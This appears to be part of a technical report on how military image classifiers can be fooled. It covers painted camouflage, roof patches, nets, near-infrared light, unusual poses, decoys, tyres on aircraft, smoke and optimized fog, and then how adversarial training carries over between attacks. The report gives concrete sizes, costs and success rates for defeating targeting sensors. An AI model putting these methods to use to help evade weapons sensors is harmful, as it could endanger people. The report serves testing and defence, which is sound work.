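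A tank also has far more surface to cover than a model car. A box 7 m long, 3.5 m wide and 2.4 m high has about 75 m² of top and sides, and on a real tank some of that is tracks, optics and stowed equipment. Turning the turret moves part of the pattern relative to the rest. Dirt reduces the contrast. If dust that reflects 30% of the light hides 60% of the surface, the white paint described earlier drops from 85% reflectance to 52% and the black rises from 5% to 20%, so the difference between them falls from 80 percentage points to 32.

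Patterns that depend on a few spots are especially fragile, because mud or a bush can hide those spots. Liu and colleagues countered this by blanking out random parts of the texture during optimization. Without that step, success in the simulator fell by 6 to 7 points.

How a pattern looks to people also limits the choice of paint. *CNCA* lets the attacker request a style in words, such as graffiti or zebra stripes. Soldiers may accept an odd pattern in greens and browns, but colourful graffiti makes their vehicle easier for enemy gunners to spot by eye.

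### Patches on cars seen from above

Few published tests have used aerial footage of patches on full-sized vehicles. RAND's flights over a Jeep are one example. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report another in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and note that earlier attacks on cars had used only simulators or toy cars. They fixed printed sheets of 1.19 × 0.84 m to car roofs, or laid three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, around a parked car. They filmed a side street from a building at a height of 40 m and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

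Du and colleagues had strong advantages as attackers, since they knew the detector's internals and computed the patches for each place from at least 500 photographs of it. The table shows how much the patches reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present. The digital figures are averages, and the outdoor figures are ranges across different cars and lighting conditions.

| Patch and place | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimized | Outdoors, optimized |
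|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Strips around car, side street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

Such a reduction hides a car only if it brings the score below the detector's threshold, which was 0.5 here. For a car that normally scores 0.9, the weakest roof result in the car park would lower the score to about 0.67, so the detector would still report the car. The strongest result in the side street would lower it to 0.18, and the detector would miss the car. Both results come from the same white car, which was in sun in the car park and in shade in the street.

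The outdoor evidence is limited. The 7,351 video frames show only three cars, in eleven combinations of car, place, patch, lighting and movement. Woo and Lee acknowledge in their results table that their outdoor figures also come from this experiment, so the two papers together provide only one physical test.

Du and colleagues didn't test random patterns outdoors, so how much of the effect came from the optimization is unknown. Woo and Lee's digital results suggest that the share depends on the measure. Mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms, was 56.2 without patches, 20.0 with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0 with an optimized one. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimized patterns, but the random pattern lowered mAP by 72% as much as the optimized one did. It lowered confidence by only 40% as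 much.

They also smoothed some of the ground strips until each was almost a single colour. The smoothed strips still cut confidence by 47% in the digital test, compared with 21% for random strips. An enemy might get a useful part of the effect from a plain strip of well-chosen colour, which is much easier to make and less sensitive to blur.

A crew can put up a patch in minutes, but a patch on the roof does little against a camera at ground level. Strips on the ground protect a vehicle only while it stays between them, and wind or careless parking can spoil the alignment. Du and colleagues printed their patterns on coated paper, which was good enough for an experiment but wouldn't last long on a tank in the rain.

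### Nets, branches and covers

A net hides part of a vehicle's surface and breaks up its outline, because the loose folds cover the hull's straight edges and distort the shadow underneath. This leaves less information for a classifier that relies on wheels, a barrel or the angle of a turret.

Nets also change how a vehicle looks to a heat camera. Suppose a hull is at 47 °C, the ground at 17 °C and a net at 20 °C. If all three radiate as perfect emitters, the hull gives off about 594 watts per square metre, the ground 401 and the net 418. A net that hides 70% of the hull brings the average down to

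0.7 × 418 + 0.3 × 594 = 471,

so only 36% of the original contrast with the ground remains. This holds for a camera too far away to see the gaps. A closer one sees hot spots through them, and a net that touches the hull or hangs over the exhaust soon warms up.

There are few public measurements of how ordinary camouflage affects trained detectors. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) report one in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. The test photographs showed up to seven of the types under foliage (93 images), netting (141) or multispectral covers (69), which are designed to reduce heat and radar signatures as well as visibility.

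The detector did substantially worse on the camouflaged vehicles. Stein and colleagues then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised mAP by 20.1 points on real foliage and by 14.4 on real netting. Since the edited photographs showed the same vehicles, these gains suggest that foliage and nets had lowered the detector's mAP by at least that much. The gain for multispectral covers was only 4.4 points, even with an editing model fine-tuned on real examples.

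The vehicles were close to the camera and mostly easy to see despite the camouflage. The main difficulty was telling one type from another. Confusing them could be worse than missing a vehicle, because the types included the Russian T-90 as well as the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2. A net that makes these look alike could lead a weapon to attack its own side.

Stein and colleagues also tried covering parts of the training vehicles with plain black bars, which helped less than realistic camouflage did. A tester therefore can't assume that a net has the same effect as missing pixels.

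The photographs came from the web, so each shows a vehicle that a photographer managed to find, and the best-hidden vehicles are probably missing. Most were taken at ground level. The photographs also show multispectral covers only in visible light, although much of the purpose of those covers is to hide vehicles at other wavelengths.

Nets and branches are cheap and require no knowledge of the classifier. Their main drawback is in movement, since loose nets snag on trees and can obstruct the turret. Cut branches also wilt, and green foliage does not help in snow. Fitted covers stay on while the vehicle drives but cost more. Retraining has improved classifiers' results on camouflaged vehicles, so the defender can adapt too, but only to the kinds of camouflage included in the training data.

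### Limits by spectral band

Paint and nets affect each kind of sensor differently.

| Sensor | What it records | Ordinary painted pattern | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Appears in full | Hides surface and outline |
| Near-infrared camera | Reflected light just beyond red | Depends on the pigments | Depends on the dyes |
| Thermal camera | Heat given off | Mostly disappears | Hides warm surfaces until it warms up |
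| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Disappears | Needs conducting or absorbing material |

Most paints, whatever their colour, give off heat about equally well at the same temperature, so a black-and-white pattern nearly vanishes in a thermal image. In strong sun, the black areas get hotter and the pattern may faintly reappear. To make a lasting thermal pattern, a crew has to control temperature or use special coatings. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) cites a wearable design by Wei and colleagues that fools thermal detectors, so such attacks are possible, at least on people.

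Radar does not detect colour. A common targeting radar has a wavelength of about 3 cm, while a coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, so the waves pass through the paint and bounce off the metal. Changing the radar image requires radar-absorbing material, metal reflectors or a different shape.

Leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a green paint that matches a hedge to the eye can look almost black beside it in a near-infrared image. Armies choose pigments with this in mind.

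Public data on how paint or nets affect vehicle classifiers are even harder to find for thermal or radar images than for visible light. An assessment of a weapon with an infrared seeker shouldn't use a success rate from ordinary photographs.

### A pattern that only the camera sees

Zimmer and colleagues attacked traffic-sign classifiers with near-infrared light. They printed a pattern on transparent film and shone an infrared torch through it onto a sign, using equipment that cost less than $50. People see an ordinary sign, but a camera without an infrared filter records the pattern.

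In outdoor tests with a stationary camera, Zimmer and colleagues used ten patterns for each error they were trying to cause, and 80% to 100% of the patterns worked, depending on the error. From a car passing at 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames.

All the physical tests used fairly dim light, up to about 1,100 lux, while direct midday sun gives about 100,000. The torch has less effect in brighter light. In a digital test that tried to make the classifier misread speed limit signs as the lowest limit, the attack succeeded 96% of the time at 10 lux and 92% at 2,000 lux, but only 41% at 4,000. An infrared filter on the camera would stop the attack, but it would also worsen the camera's view at night. In the field, the torch has to stay near the target, where anyone with night-vision goggles can easily see it.

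People cannot see the pattern, but it greatly changes the sensor's image. Zimmer and colleagues model the lit areas by adding a fraction of the red value to each colour channel, and the fraction is largest for red. Suppose the red value is 0.6 and the fraction for red is one half. Red then rises by 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps. If this happens in 256 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, the red channel alone gives an L2 change of 0.3 × √256 = 4.8. The usual limits for images of this size are eight brightness steps and an L2 change of 0.5, so the pattern exceeds both almost tenfold.

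Their defence confirms that software can easily detect the pattern. It counts the separate shapes in the image of a sign and rejects signs with too many. Only about 2% of attacks got past it when the camera was stationary, but 25% did when the camera was in a moving car.

### From materials to test parameters

A tester can describe each method by what the enemy settles in advance and what happens afterwards.

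| Method | The enemy chooses | The tester samples | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | Colour of each panel | View, light, season, dirt, wear | Available colours; no paint on optics or tracks |
| Patches and strips | Pattern, size, position | View, light, crooked placement, creases | Total area; strips only for parked vehicles |
| Nets and foliage | Material and coverage | View, folds, wind, wilting, engine heat | Weight; room for the turret and exhaust |
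| Near-infrared light | Pattern and lamp | View, daylight, camera filter | Distance from lamp to target |

The enemy must commit to an option in advance, so the test should report the highest average error rate among the options. Stein and colleagues' generated images suggest a starting list of covers: branches, hay, moss, netting, tarpaulin and hessian. Testing each at light, moderate and heavy coverage gives 18 options. At 200 photographs per option, the test needs 3,600, about twelve times as many camouflaged photographs as Stein and colleagues had in their test set.

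Even then, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, and the highest of 18 noisy estimates will tend to be too high. The tester should photograph the worst option again and report the error rate from the new photos.

### What a norm limit covers

The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the brightness range. If pixel values are proportional to reflected light, the dust figures above imply that this budget covers a coating of dust hiding about 5% of a white panel. It also covers slight fading and small differences between batches of paint. A deliberate two-tone scheme, a net or a near-infrared projection changes pixel values by far more than the budget allows.

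An L0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels, comes closest to describing a patch. A model that withstood every change to 400 pixels would withstand any patch of that size. But the limit also allows scattered changes to the sky and the road, and the ground area it covers changes with distance. At 5 cm of ground per pixel, the roof sheet that Du and colleagues used covers about 400 pixels. At 15 cm per pixel, it covers about 44, and a 400-pixel limit would let the attacker repaint 9 m², more than the car's entire area seen from above.

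A norm works better as a limit on changes to the paint than on changes to the image. A tester could require that no panel's reflectance differ from that of the army's standard colour by more than 20 percentage points, which would allow the same changes to the paint at any distance. This limit wouldn't describe a net, which adds folds and shadows that paint can't produce.

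## Pose, decoys and sensor noise

A classifier can misidentify a vehicle in its ordinary paint if the vehicle's pose is rare in the training photographs. An enemy can also put out decoys, or degrade the image with smoke or bright light. A perturbation budget limits small changes to a clean image, so it doesn't describe any of these cases.

### Unusual poses

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats pose as a separate action set, in which the attacker may turn an object in any direction and by any amount. Its example is *Strike (with) a Pose*, in which Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83% of the renderings that showed the objects upright at ordinary distances. When the researchers gave each object random orientations and positions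 within the camera's view, median accuracy fell to 3.09%.

For each object, they also took 100 poses that the classifier had got right and changed one setting at a time to random values. A new pitch angle typically caused an error 83% of the time, a new yaw angle 69% and a sideways shift 42%. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch or 10 degrees of yaw. But the starting poses came from the random set, so many were probably odd views that the classifier had barely got right. A tank in plain side view may tolerate a larger turn.

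Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. This is weaker evidence of a shared vulnerability than it looks, because AlexNet misclassified more than 99% of random poses.

Training AlexNet on odd poses helped mainly with the objects it was trained on. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. A buyer who tests a classifier on new poses of the vehicles it was trained on will therefore get a result that overstates how well it handles other vehicles.

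Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used much milder changes, rotating flat photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their width and height. To find the worst case for each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

| Test set | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 |
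|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient methods did badly here. After 200 steps of PGD on the angle and shift, ImageNet accuracy was still 63.1%, about the same as after one random change. The loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so the search gets stuck on a minor peak. A tester who relied on PGD would have concluded that choosing the pose gives an enemy no advantage. Only three numbers vary, so trying a whole grid of values is practical and much more reliable.

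Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8% by training on the worst of ten random changes to each picture. Accuracy on unchanged pictures did not fall. Adding a vote over several randomly turned copies of each image raised worst-case accuracy to about 56%. A moving drone already collects different views, so a vote over video frames might also help.

The two experiments used AlexNet, which dates from 2012, and Inception-v3, which dates from 2015. Many later models were trained on far larger and more varied datasets, so the percentages can't replace testing a current model, though a tester could reuse both experimental designs almost unchanged.

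### Who chooses the angle

A crew chooses its vehicle's heading and the ground the vehicle stands on, while the drone's operator chooses the direction, height and distance of the view. If h is the vehicle's heading and a is the compass direction from the vehicle to the drone, the side facing the drone depends only on a − h. When every value of a is equally likely, so is every value of a − h, and the crew gains nothing by choosing h.

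Suppose a classifier errs on 80% of images taken from a 60-degree sector behind a tank and on 5% of images from anywhere else. Against a drone that arrives from a random direction, every heading gives an error rate of

(60 × 80% + 300 × 5%) / 360 = 17.5%.

A crew that knows the drone will come from the west can turn the tank's rear to the west and raise this to 80%. If the crew knows only that the drone will come from somewhere in a 120-degree arc, it can reach at most 42.5%. A drone that circles the tank before attacking will see it from outside the weak sector whichever way the crew turns it.

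The crew has much less control over tilt. A tank can climb a slope of about 30 degrees, and only about 7% of all possible orientations lie within 30 degrees of upright. But in an image from a camera pointed down at 45 degrees, a level tank appears pitched by 45 degrees. The drone's height can therefore produce more unusual views than the crew can by tilting the tank, and a classifier trained on ground-level photographs may fail on aerial images even if the enemy does nothing.

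Precision is another obstacle, because a crew can't hold one exact angle to a moving camera. Engstrom and colleagues found that only a small number of the 775 combinations caused errors for most images, although at least a fifth of them caused errors for a substantial minority.

Placement gives the crew more options. A tank parked in a row of lorries has lorries beside it whichever way the drone arrives, and a tank parked halfway inside a barn is partly hidden from most directions. Surroundings can strongly affect a classifier's output. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain background partly because earlier studies had found that classifiers can sometimes label a picture correctly after someone has removed the object from it. A tester can treat placement and heading, like paint, as choices that the crew makes before it knows where the drone will come from.

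### Decoys have no starting image

A photograph of a dummy tank isn't an altered copy of a photograph of a real tank or an empty field, so there is no original image from which to measure a perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that the undisguised face of a person in disguise matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it beforehand. Robust accuracy starts from correctly classified images, so it excludes decoys.

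Robustness to small changes can help a decoy succeed. If the image of a dummy tank lies within ε of an image of a real one, a classifier that is robust around the real image must also classify the dummy as a tank.

Some decoys resemble the target to any observer, while others fool only the model, like the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Detecting a convincing dummy requires evidence beyond the image, such as heat, radar or movement. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough and that a decoy has to imitate an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", according to *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), an article on the defence news site The War Zone.

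A tester can tell the two kinds apart by showing the same images to the model and to trained analysts. If only the model misidentifies them, retraining or a human check may solve the problem. If the analysts do too, a better image classifier probably won't help.

Correctly identifying a drone from an image doesn't always show whether it is dangerous. The Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 were probably of the Gerbera type, which can carry explosives or serve as decoys, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. A classifier that labels one "Gerbera" is right whether or not it carries explosives.

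The number of decoys also matters, and an error rate per image doesn't capture it. Suppose a model classifies 90% of real launchers and 60% of dummies as launchers, and the enemy has 20 real launchers. With 10 dummies, the model classifies 18 real launchers and 6 dummies as launchers, so an army that fires one missile at each wastes 25% of its missiles. With 40 dummies, the model's error rates are the same, but it classifies 24 dummies as launchers and the army wastes 57% of its missiles.

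### Tyres on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on top of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires* (CNN, September 2023), Cotovio and Mezzofiore quoted a NATO official who believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones but didn't know whether they would have any effect. Others suggested that the tyres might stop explosion fragments or make the aircraft harder to see at night. CNN could not verify their purpose.

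Another explanation was that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that recognise a target by comparing it with stored pictures. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* based its case for this on timing, because the tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced that it had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. But Ukraine was also attacking Russian airfields with drones in those weeks, so the timing fits the other explanations too.

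A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript in *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024, from the Washington think tank CSIS). The War Zone reported her remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, and the trade site DroneXL (2024) also used it to explain the tactic. But in that passage of the transcript, Moore doesn't name Russia, say what the tyres were for or cite a test.

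The satellite images prove that the tyres were there. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has not explained them, so their purpose has only been inferred by outsiders. The only evidence that tyres confuse models is Moore's statement. She was well placed to know, because her command was testing such models, but she gave no error rates. None of these accounts describes a missile that missed a bomber because of tyres. DroneXL reports that bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, still had up to 20 tyres on each wing in October 2024. This suggests that somebody in the Russian air force thought them worthwhile, but tyres are so cheap that their continued use is weak evidence that they work.

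If Moore is right, the example is striking because the tyres change the aircraft's appearance so little. Twenty tyres, each 65 cm across, cover about 6.6 m², or roughly 5% of one Tu-95 wing. They leave the outline intact, and a person can still recognise the bomber. A proper test would photograph an aircraft with and without tyres through the kind of seeker the missile uses, which for the Neptune is reportedly infrared, and repeat the comparison with other clutter of the same size.

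Moore argued that if a model needs six months of retraining to recognise planes with tyres on them, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. If the enemy changes its cover every T weeks and never reuses one, and the defender needs R weeks to retrain, the model is up to date (T − R)/T of the time, or never if R is at least T. With a new cover every 8 weeks, a model that takes one week to retrain is current 88% of the time, while one that takes 26 weeks is never current. The event's moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week, in which case even one week is too slow.

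### Noise, smoke, dazzle and jamming

An enemy can also interfere with the picture between the target and the classifier. The options differ mainly in how much the enemy controls.

| Disturbance | Effect | What the enemy can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | Grain, glare, dust and haze | Only when and where to operate |
| Smoke | Hides part of the scene or lowers its contrast | Place, time and rough density; the wind shapes it |
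| Dazzle | A bright light washes out part or all of the picture | Direction and timing, if the enemy knows where the camera is |
| Jamming | Radio interference with links, navigation or radar | Direction, timing, frequency and power |

Natural noise can degrade images without any attacker. At the CSIS event, Alex Miller, a chief technology officer in the US Army, said that optics don't cope well when light bounces off moisture and sand, a problem that laboratory tests tend to miss.

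Dazzle and jamming can target a particular sensor, while smoke can only cover an area. Jamming doesn't change the picture in an ordinary camera, and The War Zone notes that image-matching seekers are immune to it. But jamming can still cut the link that carries video to a classifier on the ground, or send a drone off course. According to the Arms Control Association, the chief of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming for the drones that entered Poland, though Belarus is Russia's ally and had reason to prefer that explanation.

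Radar is a special case because it builds its picture from radio waves. A simple jammer fills that picture with noise, but an advanced one can send back altered copies of the radar's pulses, which appear as false objects and so act more like decoys than noise.

Random noise does far less damage than an optimized change of the same size because most of its effects on the score cancel out, as in the linear toy classifier. It also differs from frame to frame, so averaging 25 frames of a still scene cuts independent random noise to a fifth of its strength, but doesn't weaken a painted pattern or a steady glare.

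Smoke and dazzle mostly remove information, so they are better at hiding a tank than at making a bus look like one. Software can often detect that a picture is washed out or has too little contrast, and a designer can make the weapon hold fire when that happens. This protects the bus, but an enemy that only wanted to stop the attack still succeeds. A test should therefore count how often the weapon holds fire separately from how often it assigns a wrong label.

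### Fog that looks natural

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, describe an attack that seems to combine the damage of an optimized pattern with the look of ordinary weather. They tested it on eight classifiers that sort aerial and satellite photographs into types of land use. A program generates a smooth, irregular fog mask C and blends it with the photograph x:

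x′ = 0.6·F + 0.4·x, where F = 0.8·C + 0.2.

The added 0.2 makes the fog whiter. Before the mask was optimized, most models kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy at this density. The attack then adjusts the mask in 20 rounds, much as PGD adjusts pixels, and smooths it slightly after each round. Of the photographs that the models classified correctly without fog, the optimized fog caused errors on an average of 96.8% in one collection and 99.96% in a larger one.

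Much of the attack is a small norm-bounded perturbation laid over fog. Each of the 20 rounds moves a mask value by at most one brightness step, and the blending multiplies that change by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The finished image therefore differs by at most 9.6 steps per value from one with the same fog and smoothing but no optimization. The usual L-infinity budget is 8 steps.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the attack only in software, though they call it "physically plausible" and a practical threat. One pixel in the smaller collection covers about 35 cm of ground after resizing, and each photograph is about 78 m across. To carry out the attack outdoors, someone would have to set the density of real fog separately for patches about that size, over the whole area, and hold it steady during the exposure. A breeze of 1 metre per second would move the pattern by almost three pixels every second. The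 mask also has separate values for red, green and blue, whereas real fog is nearly grey. The attacker computes the mask from the finished photograph, but real fog would have to be in place before the photograph was taken.

Even in software, ordinary processing sometimes removed much of the effect. JPEG compression cut the fog attack's success rate against one model from 96.6% to 30.1%, not far above PGD's 21.6% after the same compression. The fog attack did much better against a smoothing defence on another model, succeeding 68.3% of the time, compared with 23.8% for PGD.

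A real scene could look like a plausible attack image, but an enemy may not be able to produce that scene on purpose. A crew can wait for fog or lay smoke, which gives it some control over density but none over the fine pattern. The results for unoptimized fog are therefore the relevant ones for that crew. Accuracy fell only slightly up to the density used in the attack, then steeply beyond it as the fog began to hide the scene itself.

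The success rates of 97% and above apply to an intruder who can edit the image file. Such an intruder might well prefer adding fog to adding faint pixel noise, because a hazy satellite picture gives an analyst no reason to be suspicious.

An assessment of pose attacks should also check whether a vehicle's crew could use the pose. Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of an overturned school bus that an image classifier got wrong. The photographs show that the pose can occur, but a crew that has to drive away can't overturn its vehicle.

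## Whether resistance to small perturbations carries over

If a poor score under PGD is a sign of general fragility, training that raises the score should also help against patches, odd poses and bad weather. Ford and colleagues, who traced errors under small perturbations to errors on noisy images, expected resistance to both to improve together. If the critics of norm-bounded testing are right, the training should help mainly against the attack it used. Several 2019 papers tested these predictions by training models against one kind of change and attacking them with another.

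### How adversarial training works

One step of adversarial training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current model, staying within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still using the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
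5. Repeat with a new batch. PGD has to start again each time, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

Each round of PGD takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven rounds make training roughly eight times as slow.

A large perturbation budget can stop the model from learning at all. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) made no progress when they trained directly at 16/255. They got further by training at 4/255 first, then doubling the budget and training again.

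### Glasses, stickers and rectangles

Wu and colleagues tested two defences designed for norm-bounded attacks, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, against attacks that change only part of an image. In one test, a network had to recognise ten people while the attacker chose the pixels inside a pair of glasses frames, which covered 6.5% of the picture. Against strong attacks, even the best adversarially trained model was less than 40% accurate. Without an attack, its accuracy was below 70%, compared with about 99% for an ordinary model. With randomized smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak attacks.

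They then proposed training on occlusions. For each training image, a program slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most. PGD then fills the rectangle with the most damaging pattern it can find, changing pixel values by up to half their range, and the model trains on the result. Trying every position is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions to test.

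The table compares models that classify small images of US road signs into 16 types. It gives each model's accuracy without an attack, after a PGD attack on every pixel, with stickers on stop signs, and with a square patch at a random position. The occlusion-trained model was trained using the faster search and a rectangle covering about 5% of the image.

| Training | No attack | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Stickers | Patch, 10% of image | Patch, 20% of image |
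|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 86.8% | 42.5% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.2% | Not tested | 62.5% | 66.8% | 40.4% |
| Occlusion | 95.6% | 46.9% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 70.2% |

Adversarial training clearly worked against the attack it was meant for, and some of the benefit carried over to stickers and patches. Occlusion training helped much more against both. The sticker test used only 40 stop signs, so the gap between 25% and 42.5% is seven signs.

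The results for faces are less favourable to adversarial training. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, the ordinary model was 80.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one only 48.3%. With a patch covering 20%, the ordinary model was 9.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 23.5%. An occlusion-trained model scored 98.7% and 81.2% in the same two tests. But occlusion training gave no protection against small changes to every pixel. At 8/255, the occlusion-trained model's accuracy was 0%, the same as the ordinary model's.

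Occlusion training had an advantage in these tests because patches and stickers look a lot like the rectangles used in training. It also helped against triangles and a heart shape, but those attacks still covered only part of the image. The face model with 81.2% accuracy against a 20% patch had only 24.2% accuracy against a 25% patch. A camouflage net may hide far more than 25% of a vehicle.

Wu and colleagues ran all their attacks in software. They regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to real physical attacks, because a real attacker must also cope with printing and changing viewpoints. Their view is too optimistic for a classifier in the field, where glare, dirt and blur weaken the attacker's pattern but can also cause errors by themselves.

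### Attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested more kinds of change. They trained 48 models on 100 classes from ImageNet, then attacked them with optimized fog, snow, warping, striped texture, changes to JPEG coefficients and L1 perturbations. They tested each attack at six strengths. A model's score for one attack is

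100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training against that attack).

The average over the six attacks measures resistance to attacks that the model did not train on. An ordinary model scored 14.0. Training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 raised this to 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.2%. The average for this kind of training peaked at 42.3 with a budget of 4/255, where clean accuracy was 83.9%.

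Larger budgets then made the models worse against the other attacks. As the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average for the six other attacks fell to 37.5 and clean accuracy to 74.5%. A buyer who chose between these two models by L-infinity score would pick the one with lower clean accuracy and less resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

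Training against L2 perturbations carried over better. The best L2-trained model averaged 50.7, with 76.8% clean accuracy, and L2 training substantially improved resistance to every attack except fog. This is the strongest evidence in these papers that norm-bounded training has wider benefits. The average somewhat overstates those benefits, because L1 perturbations are also norm-bounded and the JPEG attack puts a similar limit on changes to the compressed image. But the models also improved against warping, snow and striped texture, which are very different from small pixel changes.

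Whether resistance appears to carry over can depend on the strength of the test attack. One L2-trained model seemed to resist mild warping but failed under stronger warping. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, therefore recommends testing a wide range of strengths. It also found that training against warping could reduce a model's resistance to other changes.

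### One strong feature or many weak ones

Resisting one attack can require a classifier to rely on features that another attack easily destroys. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this for a simple artificial task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

Suppose a classifier must tell tanks (y = +1) from buses (y = −1). Each image has one strong feature, perhaps a gun barrel, that equals y 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.02y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Classifier A uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. Classifier B adds up the weak features and predicts "tank" if the total is positive. For tanks, the total averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so B is right about 98% of the time.

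An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, so A still works. But the small changes to the weak features add up to shift B's total by 400, and its accuracy falls to about 2%. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature and bring A's accuracy to zero. The same budget used on the weak features moves B's total by only 2, which has little effect on its accuracy.

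Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well against both attackers. Any classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always answering "tank". They prove a similar result for small pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on. Real images are much more complicated than the data in these proofs, so the proofs don't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

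Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar but milder conflict. A model trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255 was 71.0% accurate under that attack. Its accuracy was about 19% under L1 attacks, compared with 0% for an ordinary model, and 9% under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 5.9%. L-infinity training therefore gave almost no protection against changes of pose, even mild ones in a flat image. Training against L1 attacks carried over better, giving a model that was 66.2% accurate under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks.

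Training on both pixel changes and rotations raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could use whichever was worse for each image. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy dropped to 56.0%. A tank crew can also combine methods, such as painting the tank and parking it at an unusual angle. Testing each method separately would miss such combinations. Training time also grows with every attack added.

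Tramèr and Boneh also found that some models trained on handwritten digits withstood gradient attacks in a norm not used in their training but failed against attacks that used only the model's outputs. A test of whether robustness carries over should therefore include both types of attack.

### Fine detail and broad shading

Any image can be described mathematically as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are shading that changes gradually across the frame, and the high frequencies are detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Yin, Lopes and colleagues used this distinction in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) to explain why adversarial training helps against some kinds of image damage and not others.

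One study measured error rates on CIFAR-10 images after adding wave patterns of a single frequency, one at a time and all with the same L2 norm. An ordinary model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the model much more resistant to high frequencies but slightly less resistant to the lowest. In another test, with strong noise containing only low frequencies, the ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

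Random noise contains a lot of fine detail, while fog mostly changes broad shading. This fits the results of Ford and colleagues, who reported that adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy images and lowered it on foggy ones. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 96.3% to 87.3%, which accounts for about half of the loss in fog.

The loss on low-contrast images was only about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 in the earlier tests, because the ordinary model that Yin and colleagues used was less accurate on those images.

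Yin and colleagues got a similar pattern by filtering fine detail out of the images, which supports their explanation. The filter helped against noise and blur but hurt in fog and low contrast. Another experiment went against the simplest version of the theory. A model they trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog was 46.3% accurate in the heaviest fog, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary model. They suspect that a model can't learn to ignore broad shading as easily as fine detail, because broad shading carries so much of the information in natural pictures.

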